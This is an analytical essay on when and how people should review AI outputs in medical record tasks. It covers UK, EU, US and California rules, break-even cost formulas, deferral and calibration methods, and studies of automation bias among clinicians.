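The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. They define a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this has to consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, such as their health or finances.

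This definition covers the employee who signs everything, but doesn't specify how much involvement is enough. Ministers can make regulations on this point. Meanwhile, the four questions are a reasonable way to gather evidence. An organisation would find it hard to defend a reviewer who had 18 seconds per case and no access to the source, even if they had formally approved every result.

The Act also made automated decisions easier to justify. Most are now lawful if the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, get human intervention and contest the result. The stricter approach still applies to significant decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. It would probably cover an automatic result from the triage for Barrett's oesophagus, because the result affects a patient's care and no pathologist reviews the clear cases.

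### Software for clinicians and insurers

Under American law, some software that gives recommendations to health professionals is not a medical device if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so don't have to rely primarily on the software. FDA has no authority over such software. This exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so an AI that reads images of bowel biopsies is a device, however carefully a pathologist checks its results.

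FDA issued guidance on the exclusion in 2022. As Price describes it, software didn't qualify if it supported time-critical decisions, because people tend to rely on software in a crisis, or if it offered only one recommendation, because people tend to defer to a single recommendation. It also had to supply a lot of information about the basis for its recommendations. These conditions resemble the questions about time and about what the person sees.

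In January 2026, FDA relaxed the guidance's condition about single recommendations. It no longer intends to enforce its device rules against software that offers only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is sensible, because adding unsuitable options to a list doesn't make a doctor more independent. But it makes the remaining condition, that the doctor can review the basis for the recommendation, more important.

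Price doubts that many doctors will review the basis for a recommendation. They are short of time and already tired of computer work, so some will just take the top recommendation. FDA assesses what the software enables doctors to do, so a product can pass even if they rarely do it. A hospital that buys such a product still has to find out whether its staff have time for the review.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies when health insurers use AI to judge whether care is medically necessary. The AI may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that determination, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

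The law thus goes beyond requiring a signature and specifies what the reviewer has to look at. But it doesn't set a minimum time for each case, so an insurer could still give its physicians too many cases to review properly. The ban on AI decisions doesn't mention approvals, presumably because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave the patient without treatment.

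### Preparatory tasks under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices that need an outside assessment. Others have a use on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system has to do one of these things:

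- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that falls under one of the listed uses.

The Act's recitals give examples of narrow procedural tasks, such as turning unstructured data into structured data and sorting incoming documents into categories, and of preparatory tasks, such as indexing, searching and translating documents. A recruitment office's AI could be exempt if it only copies qualifications from CVs into a table, but not if it discards the weaker candidates, because it would then materially influence who gets an interview.

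Credit scoring can't qualify for this exemption, because it profiles people and the AI Act treats any listed system that does so as high-risk. The exemption therefore doesn't conflict with the SCHUFA judgment, in which the court refused to treat the score as merely preparatory.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, resist automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking), disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties cover many of the same points as the four questions, but they don't generally require a person to approve each output, so a human on the loop can be enough. However,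 two people must confirm some biometric identifications before anyone acts on them.

None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU's institutions agreed in May to delay them (Society for Computers & Law, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The change was adopted on 29 June (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). The duties for listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028.

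### Which rules reach the three record tasks

The table applies these rules to the three tasks, on the same assumptions as the earlier ratings. It also covers the clinic that uses an extracted "no metastasis" entry to choose between surgery and drugs. The answers are plausible readings of the rules, but no court has ruled on these uses.

| Rule | Registry filter | Trial forms | Redaction | Clinic choosing treatment |
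|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and the UK's new articles | No, if the data serve only statistics | Usually no; perhaps, if an entry alone excludes a patient from the trial | Probably no | Yes, if doctors simply follow the entry |
| FDA's rules on decision support | No | No | No | Yes, unless doctors can review the basis |
| AI Act, Articles 6(3) and 14 | No: not a listed use | No: not a listed use | No: not a listed use | Yes, if the software is a medical device that needs an outside assessment |
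| California's SB 1120 | No | No | No | No, unless an insurer uses the entry to refuse care |

The answer for redaction is the least certain in the first row. Redacting a letter doesn't evaluate the patient or determine how anyone treats them, so the GDPR's general duty to keep personal data secure fits the problem better. But a surname left visible can affect a patient significantly, and the court in SCHUFA read "decision" broadly.

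The rules in the table mostly do not cover the three tasks, because they protect individuals from decisions made about them. An error in a registry or a trial distorts a conclusion about many people, and a failed redaction discloses information but is not a decision about anyone. These harms can still be serious. Other rules do cover the tasks. For example, FDA's draft guidance on AI evidence about drugs probably covers the trial forms. But an organisation that added human review only where one of the four rules required it would leave the most critical errors in its record tasks unchecked.

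A task can also come under the rules when its output is used in a new way. If a registry began using its flags to choose which patients to invite for follow-up care, an unflagged patient might miss an important appointment, and Article 22 could then apply to the reports that nobody reads.

### Is all influential advice a decision?

The SCHUFA judgment raises an objection to distinguishing tools from decision-makers. Advice is useful only if it changes some decisions, so if influence is enough to make a score a decision, every useful tool is a decision-maker and the distinction can't help anyone choose what to review.

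The judgment itself covers only a score that "plays a determining role", and it relied on the finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal commentary, likewise attributes the result to the referring court's account of how lenders behave. If lenders had regularly granted loans to people with low scores, the score would not have counted as a decision under the same reasoning.

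An experiment can also roughly measure how much an AI influences decisions. Suppose a bank shows 100 closed loan files to one group of officers with low scores attached, and they refuse 97. A similar group sees the same files with high scores and refuses 20, so the score alone changed 77 outcomes. At another bank, officers refuse 97 files with low scores and 92 of the same files with high scores. The score changed only 5 outcomes there, because the officers found enough in the files to refuse the other loans anyway. Officers at both banks overrule a low score 3% of the time, but the score determines most of the outcomes only at the first bank.

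Even at the second bank, the score would change 2,000 outcomes over 40,000 similar files, and if the scores were biased, the same kind of applicant might lose out each time. Reach is one of the factors in criticality, so this is a reason to give the score a higher criticality rating, but it doesn't mean the officers have stopped making the decisions.

The objection is right that the difference is one of degree, since there is no natural boundary between 5 and 77. A blood test makes the line even harder to draw. Doctors act on a high potassium reading nearly every time, so a swap test like the bank's would show that the reading has a very large influence. A doctor who treats the number without looking at the patient has let the laboratory decide. But the reading is still a tool for a doctor who follows it because it is usually right and can recognise some of the cases where it isn't. If the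 patient is well and the heart tracing is normal, for example, this doctor may suspect a damaged sample and ask for another test.

The objection succeeds when the person can't recognise an error. Price gives the example of IDx-DR, an AI that screens for eye disease caused by diabetes and is meant for places where no eye specialist is available. The staff who operate it generally can't judge the images, so the AI is the decision-maker by design, and much of its value comes from that. Asking staff to approve each result would put a human in the loop without making the results any safer. Patients depend instead on how well the developer and the regulator tested the device.

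## Choosing how much to review

Once an organisation has rated how critical its AI's outputs are and knows which ones in effect determine the decision, it has four main options. It can have a person check every output, only those in which the AI has low confidence, or only the highly critical ones, or it can release everything and audit a random sample. The right choice depends on how often the AI is wrong, how much harm an error does, how many errors the reviewers catch and what their time costs.

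### The break-even rule

Suppose an output has a probability p of being wrong, and an error that nobody catches causes a loss L. Releasing the output without review then costs p × L on average. A review costs r and catches a share c of the errors (the catch rate), so reviewing the output costs r + p × (1 − c) × L on average. Review is the cheaper of the two when

p × c × L > r

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves an equivalent rule for the fields that software reads from invoices and bank statements. Because L, r and the reviewers' success differ between fields, no single confidence threshold suits every field.

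Suppose an AI is wrong in 2% of its outputs, reviewers catch 80% of the errors, and each review costs 2. If an uncaught error causes a loss of L, each review prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × L = 0.016L, so review is worthwhile once L exceeds 2 / 0.016 = 125. If L is 100,000, review is worthwhile until the error rate p falls below 2 / (0.8 × 100,000) = 0.0025%, or one error in 40,000 outputs.

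Manufacturers have long used a version of this rule that leaves out the catch rate. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) takes an example from the statistician W. Edwards Deming. A department store pays $0.25 to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later, so checking saves money if more than one transaction in 2,000 is wrong. One in 1,000 is wrong, so the store should check them all. But this assumes that the checkers find every mistake. If they found only 40%, each $0.25 check would prevent an average loss of only $0.20, and the store would do better not to check.

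Reviewing an output delays other work when reviewer time is scarce. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of workflows that use AI, counts this delay as a congestion cost. The busier the reviewers are, the more likely an error has to be before a check is worthwhile.

L is usually the hardest number to estimate. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, points out that the harm from accepting a defective part is mostly damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. The harm from a visible surname is just as hard to quantify. It is often easier to calculate the break-even value of L and judge whether the real value is plausibly higher. If the costs above are in pounds, a hospital only has to decide whether exposing a patient's medical history does more than £125 of harm.

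### Reviewers who spoil correct outputs

Reviewers also change some outputs that were right. If they spoil a share s of the correct outputs, and each spoiled output causes a loss M, review pays when

p × c × L − (1 − p) × s × M > r

Suppose the reviewers in the example spoil 0.5% of correct outputs, and a spoiled output does as much harm as an AI error. At a 2% error rate, L must then exceed about 180, instead of 125, for review to be worthwhile. The effect is much larger when the AI is rarely wrong. With L at 100,000, the error rate p above which review is worthwhile rises from 0.0025% to about 0.62%. Below that rate, the reviewers do more harm than they prevent. A higher L doesn't make review worthwhile there, because it also increases the harm from the reviewers' own errors.

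M, the harm done when a reviewer changes a correct output, is often smaller than L, the harm done by an AI error. A reviewer who masks a harmless word in a discharge letter does little damage, so the simpler rule is nearly right for redaction. But a reviewer who changes a correct dose on a trial form does as much harm as an AI that misreads one.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) simulated fallible reviewers for a classifier that uses weather and river-flow data to judge whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. The classifier was right on 92.7% of all days and on about 93% of the days it sent for review. Reviewers with 95% accuracy raised overall accuracy to 93.6%, but reviewers with 90% accuracy lowered it to 91.3%. In this setup the reviewer's answer replaces the AI's, so review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate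 than the AI on the cases sent for review.

To estimate c and s, an organisation has to record what its reviewers do. Lonkar proposes counting the errors they correct, the errors they accept, the correct outputs they change and the cases they pass on as unresolved. The organisation will find the accepted errors only if somebody checks a sample of the reviewed outputs again.

### Comparing the four options

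If all outputs had the same p and L, the break-even rule would mean reviewing all of them or none. Deming reached the same conclusion for factories with a stable process. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model checked another AI's drafts, and almost every review covered either everything or nothing. The model switched between the two near the break-even error rate. This was not the best strategy, because partial checks had some value.

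Real outputs differ in both p and L, so it is worth choosing which ones to review. Suppose an AI fills in 10,000 entries on case report forms. An error costs 1,000 in the 1,000 critical entries, such as doses, and 50 in the 9,000 others. In each group, the AI has low confidence in a tenth of the entries. It gets 11% of those and 1% of the rest wrong, so the overall error rate is again 2%. Reviewers catch 80% of the errors and introduce none, and each review costs 2.

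| Option | Entries reviewed | Cost of review | Loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| Audit of a random sample | 300 | 600 | 28,304 | 28,904 |
| Every entry | 10,000 | 20,000 | 5,800 | 25,800 |
| Low-confidence entries | 1,000 | 2,000 | 16,240 | 18,240 |
| Critical entries | 1,000 | 2,000 | 13,000 | 15,000 |
| Every entry that passes the break-even rule | 1,900 | 3,800 | 9,040 | 12,840 |

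Reviewing everything is only a little better than reviewing nothing, because most of the money goes to checking entries that are probably right and would do little harm if wrong. The audit leaves nearly all the errors in place. Its purpose is to measure the error rate, so it is worth its cost only if it improves later decisions.

Selecting entries by the AI's confidence misses nine errors in critical entries that the AI was confident about, and these errors account for more than half of the remaining loss. The cheapest option is to apply the break-even rule to each entry, which means reviewing all the critical entries and the low-confidence ones among the rest. But this requires an estimate of p for each entry, which usually comes from the AI's own confidence.

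### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Deferral means sending a case to a person because the model is too uncertain or the case is too critical. Its theory began with machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) set out the best rule for rejecting a case. Under Chow's rule, a machine should reject a case when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting it.

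If declining to answer is d times as bad as an error, the machine should answer only when its best answer has a probability of at least 1 − d. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with d = 0.2. A yes-or-no classifier then answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and otherwise declines. The break-even rule has the same form, with d = r / (c × L). If L is 1,000 and the other numbers are as before, d is 0.25%, so a person should review every output in which the AI is less than 99.75% confident.

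Chow's rule can also account for some errors being worse than others. In the river example, Yu and colleagues treat missing a dangerously warm day as 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and a false alarm as three times as bad. If the reviewer is always right, a person should check a prediction of "safe" when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, and a prediction of "too warm" only when that chance is more than a third. A cancer registry could likewise send "not reportable" predictions for review at a much lower level of doubt than "reportable" ones. *Human-centric Metric for Accelerating Pathology Reports Annotation* (2019) describes an early system that deferred pathology reports based on confidence alone.

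Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every case handed to a person, although people find some cases harder than others. Learning to defer accounts for this difference. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a system to choose between its own answer and the expert's, with a penalty for each choice that depends on the case. If the penalty for using the expert's answer is the same for every case, the problem reduces to rejection, as in Chow's rule.

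*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derives the best rule for passing cases from one model to another. The first model should defer when the second is more likely to be right by more than a set margin, which depends on how bad deferring is compared with making an error. The same rule can be applied with a person in the second model's place. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of reading a faded fax correctly and a coordinator has a 62% chance, while for an unusual abbreviation the chances are 85% and 99%. If deferring is 5% as bad as an error, the coordinator should see only the abbreviation. A rule based on the AI's confidence would send the fax first, even though the coordinator is only slightly more likely to read it correctly.

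Jitkrittum and colleagues show that choosing cases for review by the AI's confidence alone works as well as using a learned rule if the reviewer is equally reliable on every case. Confidence alone can do badly if the reviewer is good at only some kinds of case, if nobody can establish the right answer, or if new cases differ from the training data. But a learned rule needs records of how the reviewers perform, and these go out of date. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) shows that the best rule changes when the expert's reliability changes, which might happen when an experienced registrar leaves.

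A more elaborate rule is not always better. For the Columbia River task, Yu and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the classifier's errors. It ranked them slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did, but led to an average daily cost equal to 0.567 reviews, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule. Two adapted versions of learning to defer had costs of 1.05 and 1.31, both higher than the cost of using no reviewers and moving the classifier's cut-off to reflect the costs. These results come from one fairly easy task with simulated reviewers, but they suggest that an organisation should start with the simple rule.

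### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

All of these rules compare a probability with a cost, so they work only if the probability is about right. A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of outputs with that score that are correct. For example, 90% of outputs with a score of 0.9 should be correct. Suppose L is 1,000 and an AI is 99.9% confident in an output. If the score is accurate, the chance of an error is 0.1%, below the break-even rate of 0.25%, so no review is needed. But if only 98% of outputs with that score are correct, each review would prevent a loss of 16 on average, at a cost of 2.

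*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Language models that state their confidence in words or numbers are a particular concern. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of AI models that read brain scans, cites audits in which the average stated confidence in wrong answers was between 82% and 97%.

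A miscalibrated score can still rank cases correctly. This is enough if the organisation has time for a fixed number of reviews and all errors are equally harmful, because reviewers can start with the least certain case and work down the list. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows that, for a calibrated yes-or-no classifier, the least certain cases are those with probabilities closest to 50%. If some errors are more harmful than others, reviewers should start with the cases where a check is expected to prevent the most harm, and estimating that requires accurate probabilities.

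Developers can often improve calibration by comparing scores with outcomes on a set of checked cases and adjusting the scores to match. They should also use these cases to choose the threshold, then test it once on other cases. Lonkar warns against relaxing the threshold to fit the results if it fails this test.

The test has to cover the unit the organisation acts on, such as a whole form. An AI that is 99% sure of each of a form's 40 entries has only a 67% chance of getting them all right, if the errors are independent. The test also has to cover rarer groups separately. According to research that *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites, a model can look well calibrated overall while its confidence scores for uncommon conditions are so poor that using them to decide which cases to defer does harm. Rare cancers in a cancer registry could have this problem.

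Calibration can also fail on unfamiliar data. Yu and colleagues tried their classifier at ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. Chow's rule sent only 8% to 36% of the days for review, because the classifier's confidence remained high.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes ambiguity, where a case is hard to classify, from novelty, where it is unlike anything in the training data. A separate filter can check for novelty before the AI answers. Yu and colleagues' filter flagged every day at all ten stations, so a person would have had to review everything. That is a sensible fallback in a new place, but it doesn't help in choosing which cases to review.

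### The case for delegated autonomy

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score gives only the probability of an error. If an AI is 99% sure of a dose and 90% sure of an entry that no analysis uses, a reviewer should still check the dose first. This is why Jia and colleagues object to CoDoC, a system for medical images that decides when to defer based on confidence alone.

Their own 2025 proposal assigns each case to the AI alone, to a clinician alone, or to a clinician with the AI's support, before anyone sees the AI's output. The criteria for assigning cases cover the type of task, the patient's clinical context, how critical the decision is, the AI's confidence, and the known weaknesses of both the AI and the clinicians.

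For biopsies of the large bowel, the process would work as follows:

1. A quality check sends blurred slides, and those with too little tissue or the wrong kind, to a pathologist.
2. Patients with a history that the AI can't handle also go to a pathologist. After a transplant, for example, a patient may have a rare complication that the AI never learned to detect.
3. The AI classifies the remaining slides as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormal, with a low bar for anything that looks like cancer.
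4. If it is confident that a slide is normal, and the doctor who took the sample saw nothing abnormal in the bowel, the AI reports the result by itself.
5. A pathologist reviews everything else. They see the AI's prediction when it is confident of an abnormality and can ask for it when it is unsure.

The fourth step is the most valuable addition to a confidence rule because it uses evidence that isn't on the slide. An AI may be just as confident when it misreads a slide as when it is right, but the doctor has seen the bowel and so has an independent chance of noticing the mistake.

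Some evidence supports letting AI handle part of the work. Jia and colleagues cite a breast-screening study in which the AI reported confident normal results itself and referred the rest to radiologists. Compared with radiologists working alone, this detected 2.6% more of the cancers and correctly cleared 1.0% more of the healthy patients. But that scheme was earlier and simpler than the proposed bowel workflow, which Jia and colleagues don't test. They also don't say how rare a missed cancer must be before the AI may report alone. Three of the eight authors declare ties to Histofy, a digital pathology company.

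According to the paper, the saving may be smaller than it looks, because normal cases are the quickest to review. Suppose 350 of 1,000 biopsies are normal, and a pathologist needs two minutes for a normal biopsy and eight for an abnormal one. If the AI reports 250 of the normal ones, the pathologist has 25% fewer cases but saves only about 8% of the review time. Pathologists' skills may also suffer, because they learn on simple cases. If they rarely see a normal biopsy, they may come to diagnose disease too often.

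Deferral can also affect reviewers' accuracy. *OmniMed-Jev* cites a study in which clinicians who learned that a model had declined to answer missed more diagnoses than clinicians who had no model. An organisation therefore can't assume that its reviewers will have the same catch rate on deferred cases as on ordinary ones.

### What a sample can prove

To stop reviewing a type of output, an organisation needs evidence that the error rate is below the break-even rate. The earlier limit of about 3/n comes from the chance of finding no errors in n independent checks, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true rate is p. At 95% confidence, the limit is the rate that makes this chance 5%:

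(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule is a close approximation for samples of more than about 30. For example, showing that an error rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 clean checks by the rule of three and 2,995 by the exact formula in Lonkar.

In the example with L at 100,000, the break-even rate was 0.0025%. To show that the AI's error rate is lower, the checkers need 3 / 0.000025, or about 120,000, checks that find no errors. If they find one error, they need about 190,000 checks in total.

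The number of clean checks needed is about 3 × c × L / r, so it rises in proportion to the loss. At 2 each, 120,000 checks cost 240,000, as much as 2.4 uncaught errors. Paying this would make little sense for a batch of 10,000 outputs. But if people are already reviewing every output, their checks can count towards the total. British Columbia's registrars used to read about 127,000 flagged reports a year, and at that rate 120,000 checks would take about eleven months. A hospital that releases 300 redacted letters a month would need 33 years.

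These figures hold only if the checkers notice every error. If they catch only 80%, a sample may contain errors even when they find none, and the number of checks needed rises from 120,000 to 150,000. The checks must also be independent. Lonkar warns against treating invoices from one supplier's template as separate trials, since the software may misread all of them in the same way. In the extreme case, 3,000 letters from 150 templates count as only 150 checks, and the upper bound on the error rate is 2% instead of 0.1%.

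An audit is also a poor way to remove rare errors. Baudin describes a supplier who has delivered a million parts with three defects. The next batch of 1,000 has a 99.6% chance of being perfect, and inspecting 260 of its parts raises this only to 99.7%. But if an inspector finds a defect, that is strong evidence the supplier's process has changed, and Baudin recommends inspecting every part until quality recovers.

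The same approach works for AI outputs. A monthly audit of 300 outputs has a 95% chance of finding at least one error if the error rate has jumped to 1%, but only a 26% chance if it has risen to 0.1%. A small audit can therefore detect a serious failure, such as a faulty model update, but will often miss a gradual decline. Some processes never become good enough for an audit to replace full review. In several of the manufacturing cases that Papadakis analysed, firms had to inspect every item indefinitely.

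### Matching the option to the conditions

An organisation can use different options for different outputs of the same system, and move from one to another as it gathers evidence.

| Conditions | Option |
|---|---|
| Errors are very costly, and there are too few checks to show that they are rarer than the break-even rate | Review every output |
| The model, or the kind of document it reads, has changed | Review every output until a new test shows the error rate |
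| Errors all cost about the same, and the AI's confidence is calibrated on recent local cases | Review the outputs with low confidence |
| Some errors cost far more than others, and the AI's confidence is unreliable or untested | Review the outputs with high criticality |
| Some errors cost far more than others, and the AI's confidence is calibrated | Apply the break-even rule to each output |
| Enough checks show that the error rate is below break-even, and the process is stable | Audit a sample, and return to full review if the error rate rises |
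| Reviewers do more harm by spoiling correct outputs than they prevent by catching errors | Improve the review or the AI before adding more checks |

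## Making sure the reviewer catches errors

If an AI produces 10,000 outputs and 2% are wrong, its reviewers have 200 errors to find. If they catch 80% of the errors, 40 get through. If they catch 30%, 140 get through, although the reviewers have looked at just as many outputs and the organisation can still say that it has a human in the loop. In general:

errors left after review = number of outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

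A more accurate AI doesn't always leave fewer errors after review, because reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a new version is wrong 0.5% of the time and makes 50 errors instead of 200. If reviewers come to trust it and their catch rate falls from 80% to 20%, they miss 40 errors, the same number as before. In the break-even rule, the average loss that a review prevents also falls from 1.6% of L to 0.1%, so reviews that used to be worth their cost may no longer be.

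### Why reviewers can catch less as the AI improves

Reviewers miss errors partly because errors become rare as the AI improves. A coordinator who confirms 400 entries a day will see about eight errors a day if 2% of the entries are wrong, but only one every two or three days if 0.1% are wrong. When nearly every entry is correct, it is easy to fall into the habit of approving them. Experiments seldom test this directly because researchers usually make the AI err much more often than a useful product would, so that they have enough errors to study.

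The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings it assisted (2.3%), and in 93 of those 120 the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis. Pathologists therefore caught at most 27 of the 120 errors (22.5%).

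Automation bias explains little of this. The pathologist had also been wrong without the AI in 81 of the 93 readings, and gave up a correct diagnosis in only 12. The AI helped pathologists overall, since they corrected 477 of their wrong diagnoses with it and became less accurate in only 32 readings. But they were a weak check on the AI because they tended to misdiagnose the same samples the AI did.

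Even when reviewers can judge a case well by themselves, a suggestion pulls their answer towards it. Psychologists call this anchoring, and one way to measure it is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, giving its advice a weight of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. In a statistical model of the results, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate.

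That can be reasonable, because the average of two independent estimates is often better than either, and the experts did become more accurate overall. But about 7% of the time they abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI. Averaging also makes no sense for many facts in medical records. If the note gives a dose of 500 mg and the AI enters 50 mg, any dose in between would also be wrong.

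Organisations are likely to allow less time for each review once an AI seems reliable. Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of the images and found that the experts relied more on the AI when their time was limited. The experts didn't abandon correct estimates more often under the time limit, but when they did, their final answers were further from the truth than without it.

Finally, reviewers can lose the skill they need to notice errors. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, notes that researchers have documented a loss of skill among specialists who perform colonoscopies with AI. Someone who has only confirmed entries on a case report form may never learn where doctors tend to mention side effects.

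### What wrong advice does to experts

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which made the AI seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

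So even the best group missed more than half of the AI's errors. These figures show that a specialist's qualifications don't guarantee a high catch rate. They don't predict how many errors reviewers would catch with a real product, because the AI was fictitious and 30% of its later suggestions were wrong.

Training reviewers doesn't guarantee that they will catch errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with altered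 advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

The effect of a single wrong recommendation was probably larger. The scores cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three, the physicians lost about 28 points on each case with an error. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and only about 70% of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors.

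Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* that experts can do much better than this. They gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and asked them to choose fluids and drugs to support the patient's circulation. A panel of five experts had already rated every possible choice. Always following the AI's recommendation would have led to the best choice in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw the recommendation made the best choice in 56.3%, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

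The physicians chose the exact treatment that the AI recommended in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% without AI, and poor recommendations influenced them about as often as good ones. But when the advice was poor, they often chose a treatment close to the recommended one, such as one with a little more fluid, and these adjusted treatments were usually better. Several physicians wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient.

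A likely explanation for the difference is that the sepsis physicians could reason from the patient's details and adjust the treatment in small steps. A reviewer who has little information beyond the output, and can only accept or reject it, is in a worse position to catch errors.

### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compares results across tasks using Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of the typical spread between results. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

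| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |
| The same, in tasks that require a choice between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

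Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They illustrate this with three tasks that Cabrera and colleagues tested using the same design. In one, spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In another, classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%.

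A rough calculation shows how much the pair's accuracy depends on people choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's. If people's errors are independent of the AI's, and the pair is never right when both are wrong, then exactly one of the two would be right in about 48% of the hotel review cases. To reach 69% accuracy overall, people must have picked the right answer in about 60% of those cases, whereas always siding with the AI would have been right in 69% of them. In the bird task, people must have picked the right answer in about 86% of the cases where only one of the two was right, whereas always trusting themselves would have been right in only 61%.

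People and AI may work better together when creating something than when making a decision, because people can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each make the whole decision, and the person then has to choose between the two answers. Vaccaro and colleagues think the results might improve if each did just the part it was better at, but only three of the experiments tested a fixed division like this.

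The experiments all appeared between 2020 and June 2023, so they predate today's models. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises newer trials of doctors using language models. It reports that in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources but not clearly better than the AI alone. *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026) concludes more optimistically that combinations of people and AI do better than either alone. However, it is a narrative review that doesn't pool the studies' results, so it is weaker evidence about the average effect.

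The negative average isn't enough to decide whether an organisation should add review, because it compares the combination with the better of the human or the AI alone, and using the AI alone may not be acceptable for legal or ethical reasons. The results do suggest asking, for each type of output, whether the reviewer can recognise this AI's mistakes. A reviewer who would do the task worse than the AI and has no extra information probably can't.

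### Prescreening patients for cancer trials

A 2026 trial in *Nature Communications* tested this on a task close to filling in case report forms. Before a hospital can invite cancer patients to join a clinical trial, staff search their records to see who might be eligible. The researchers compared staff working alone, an AI working alone and staff working with the AI's findings on hundreds of real patient records.

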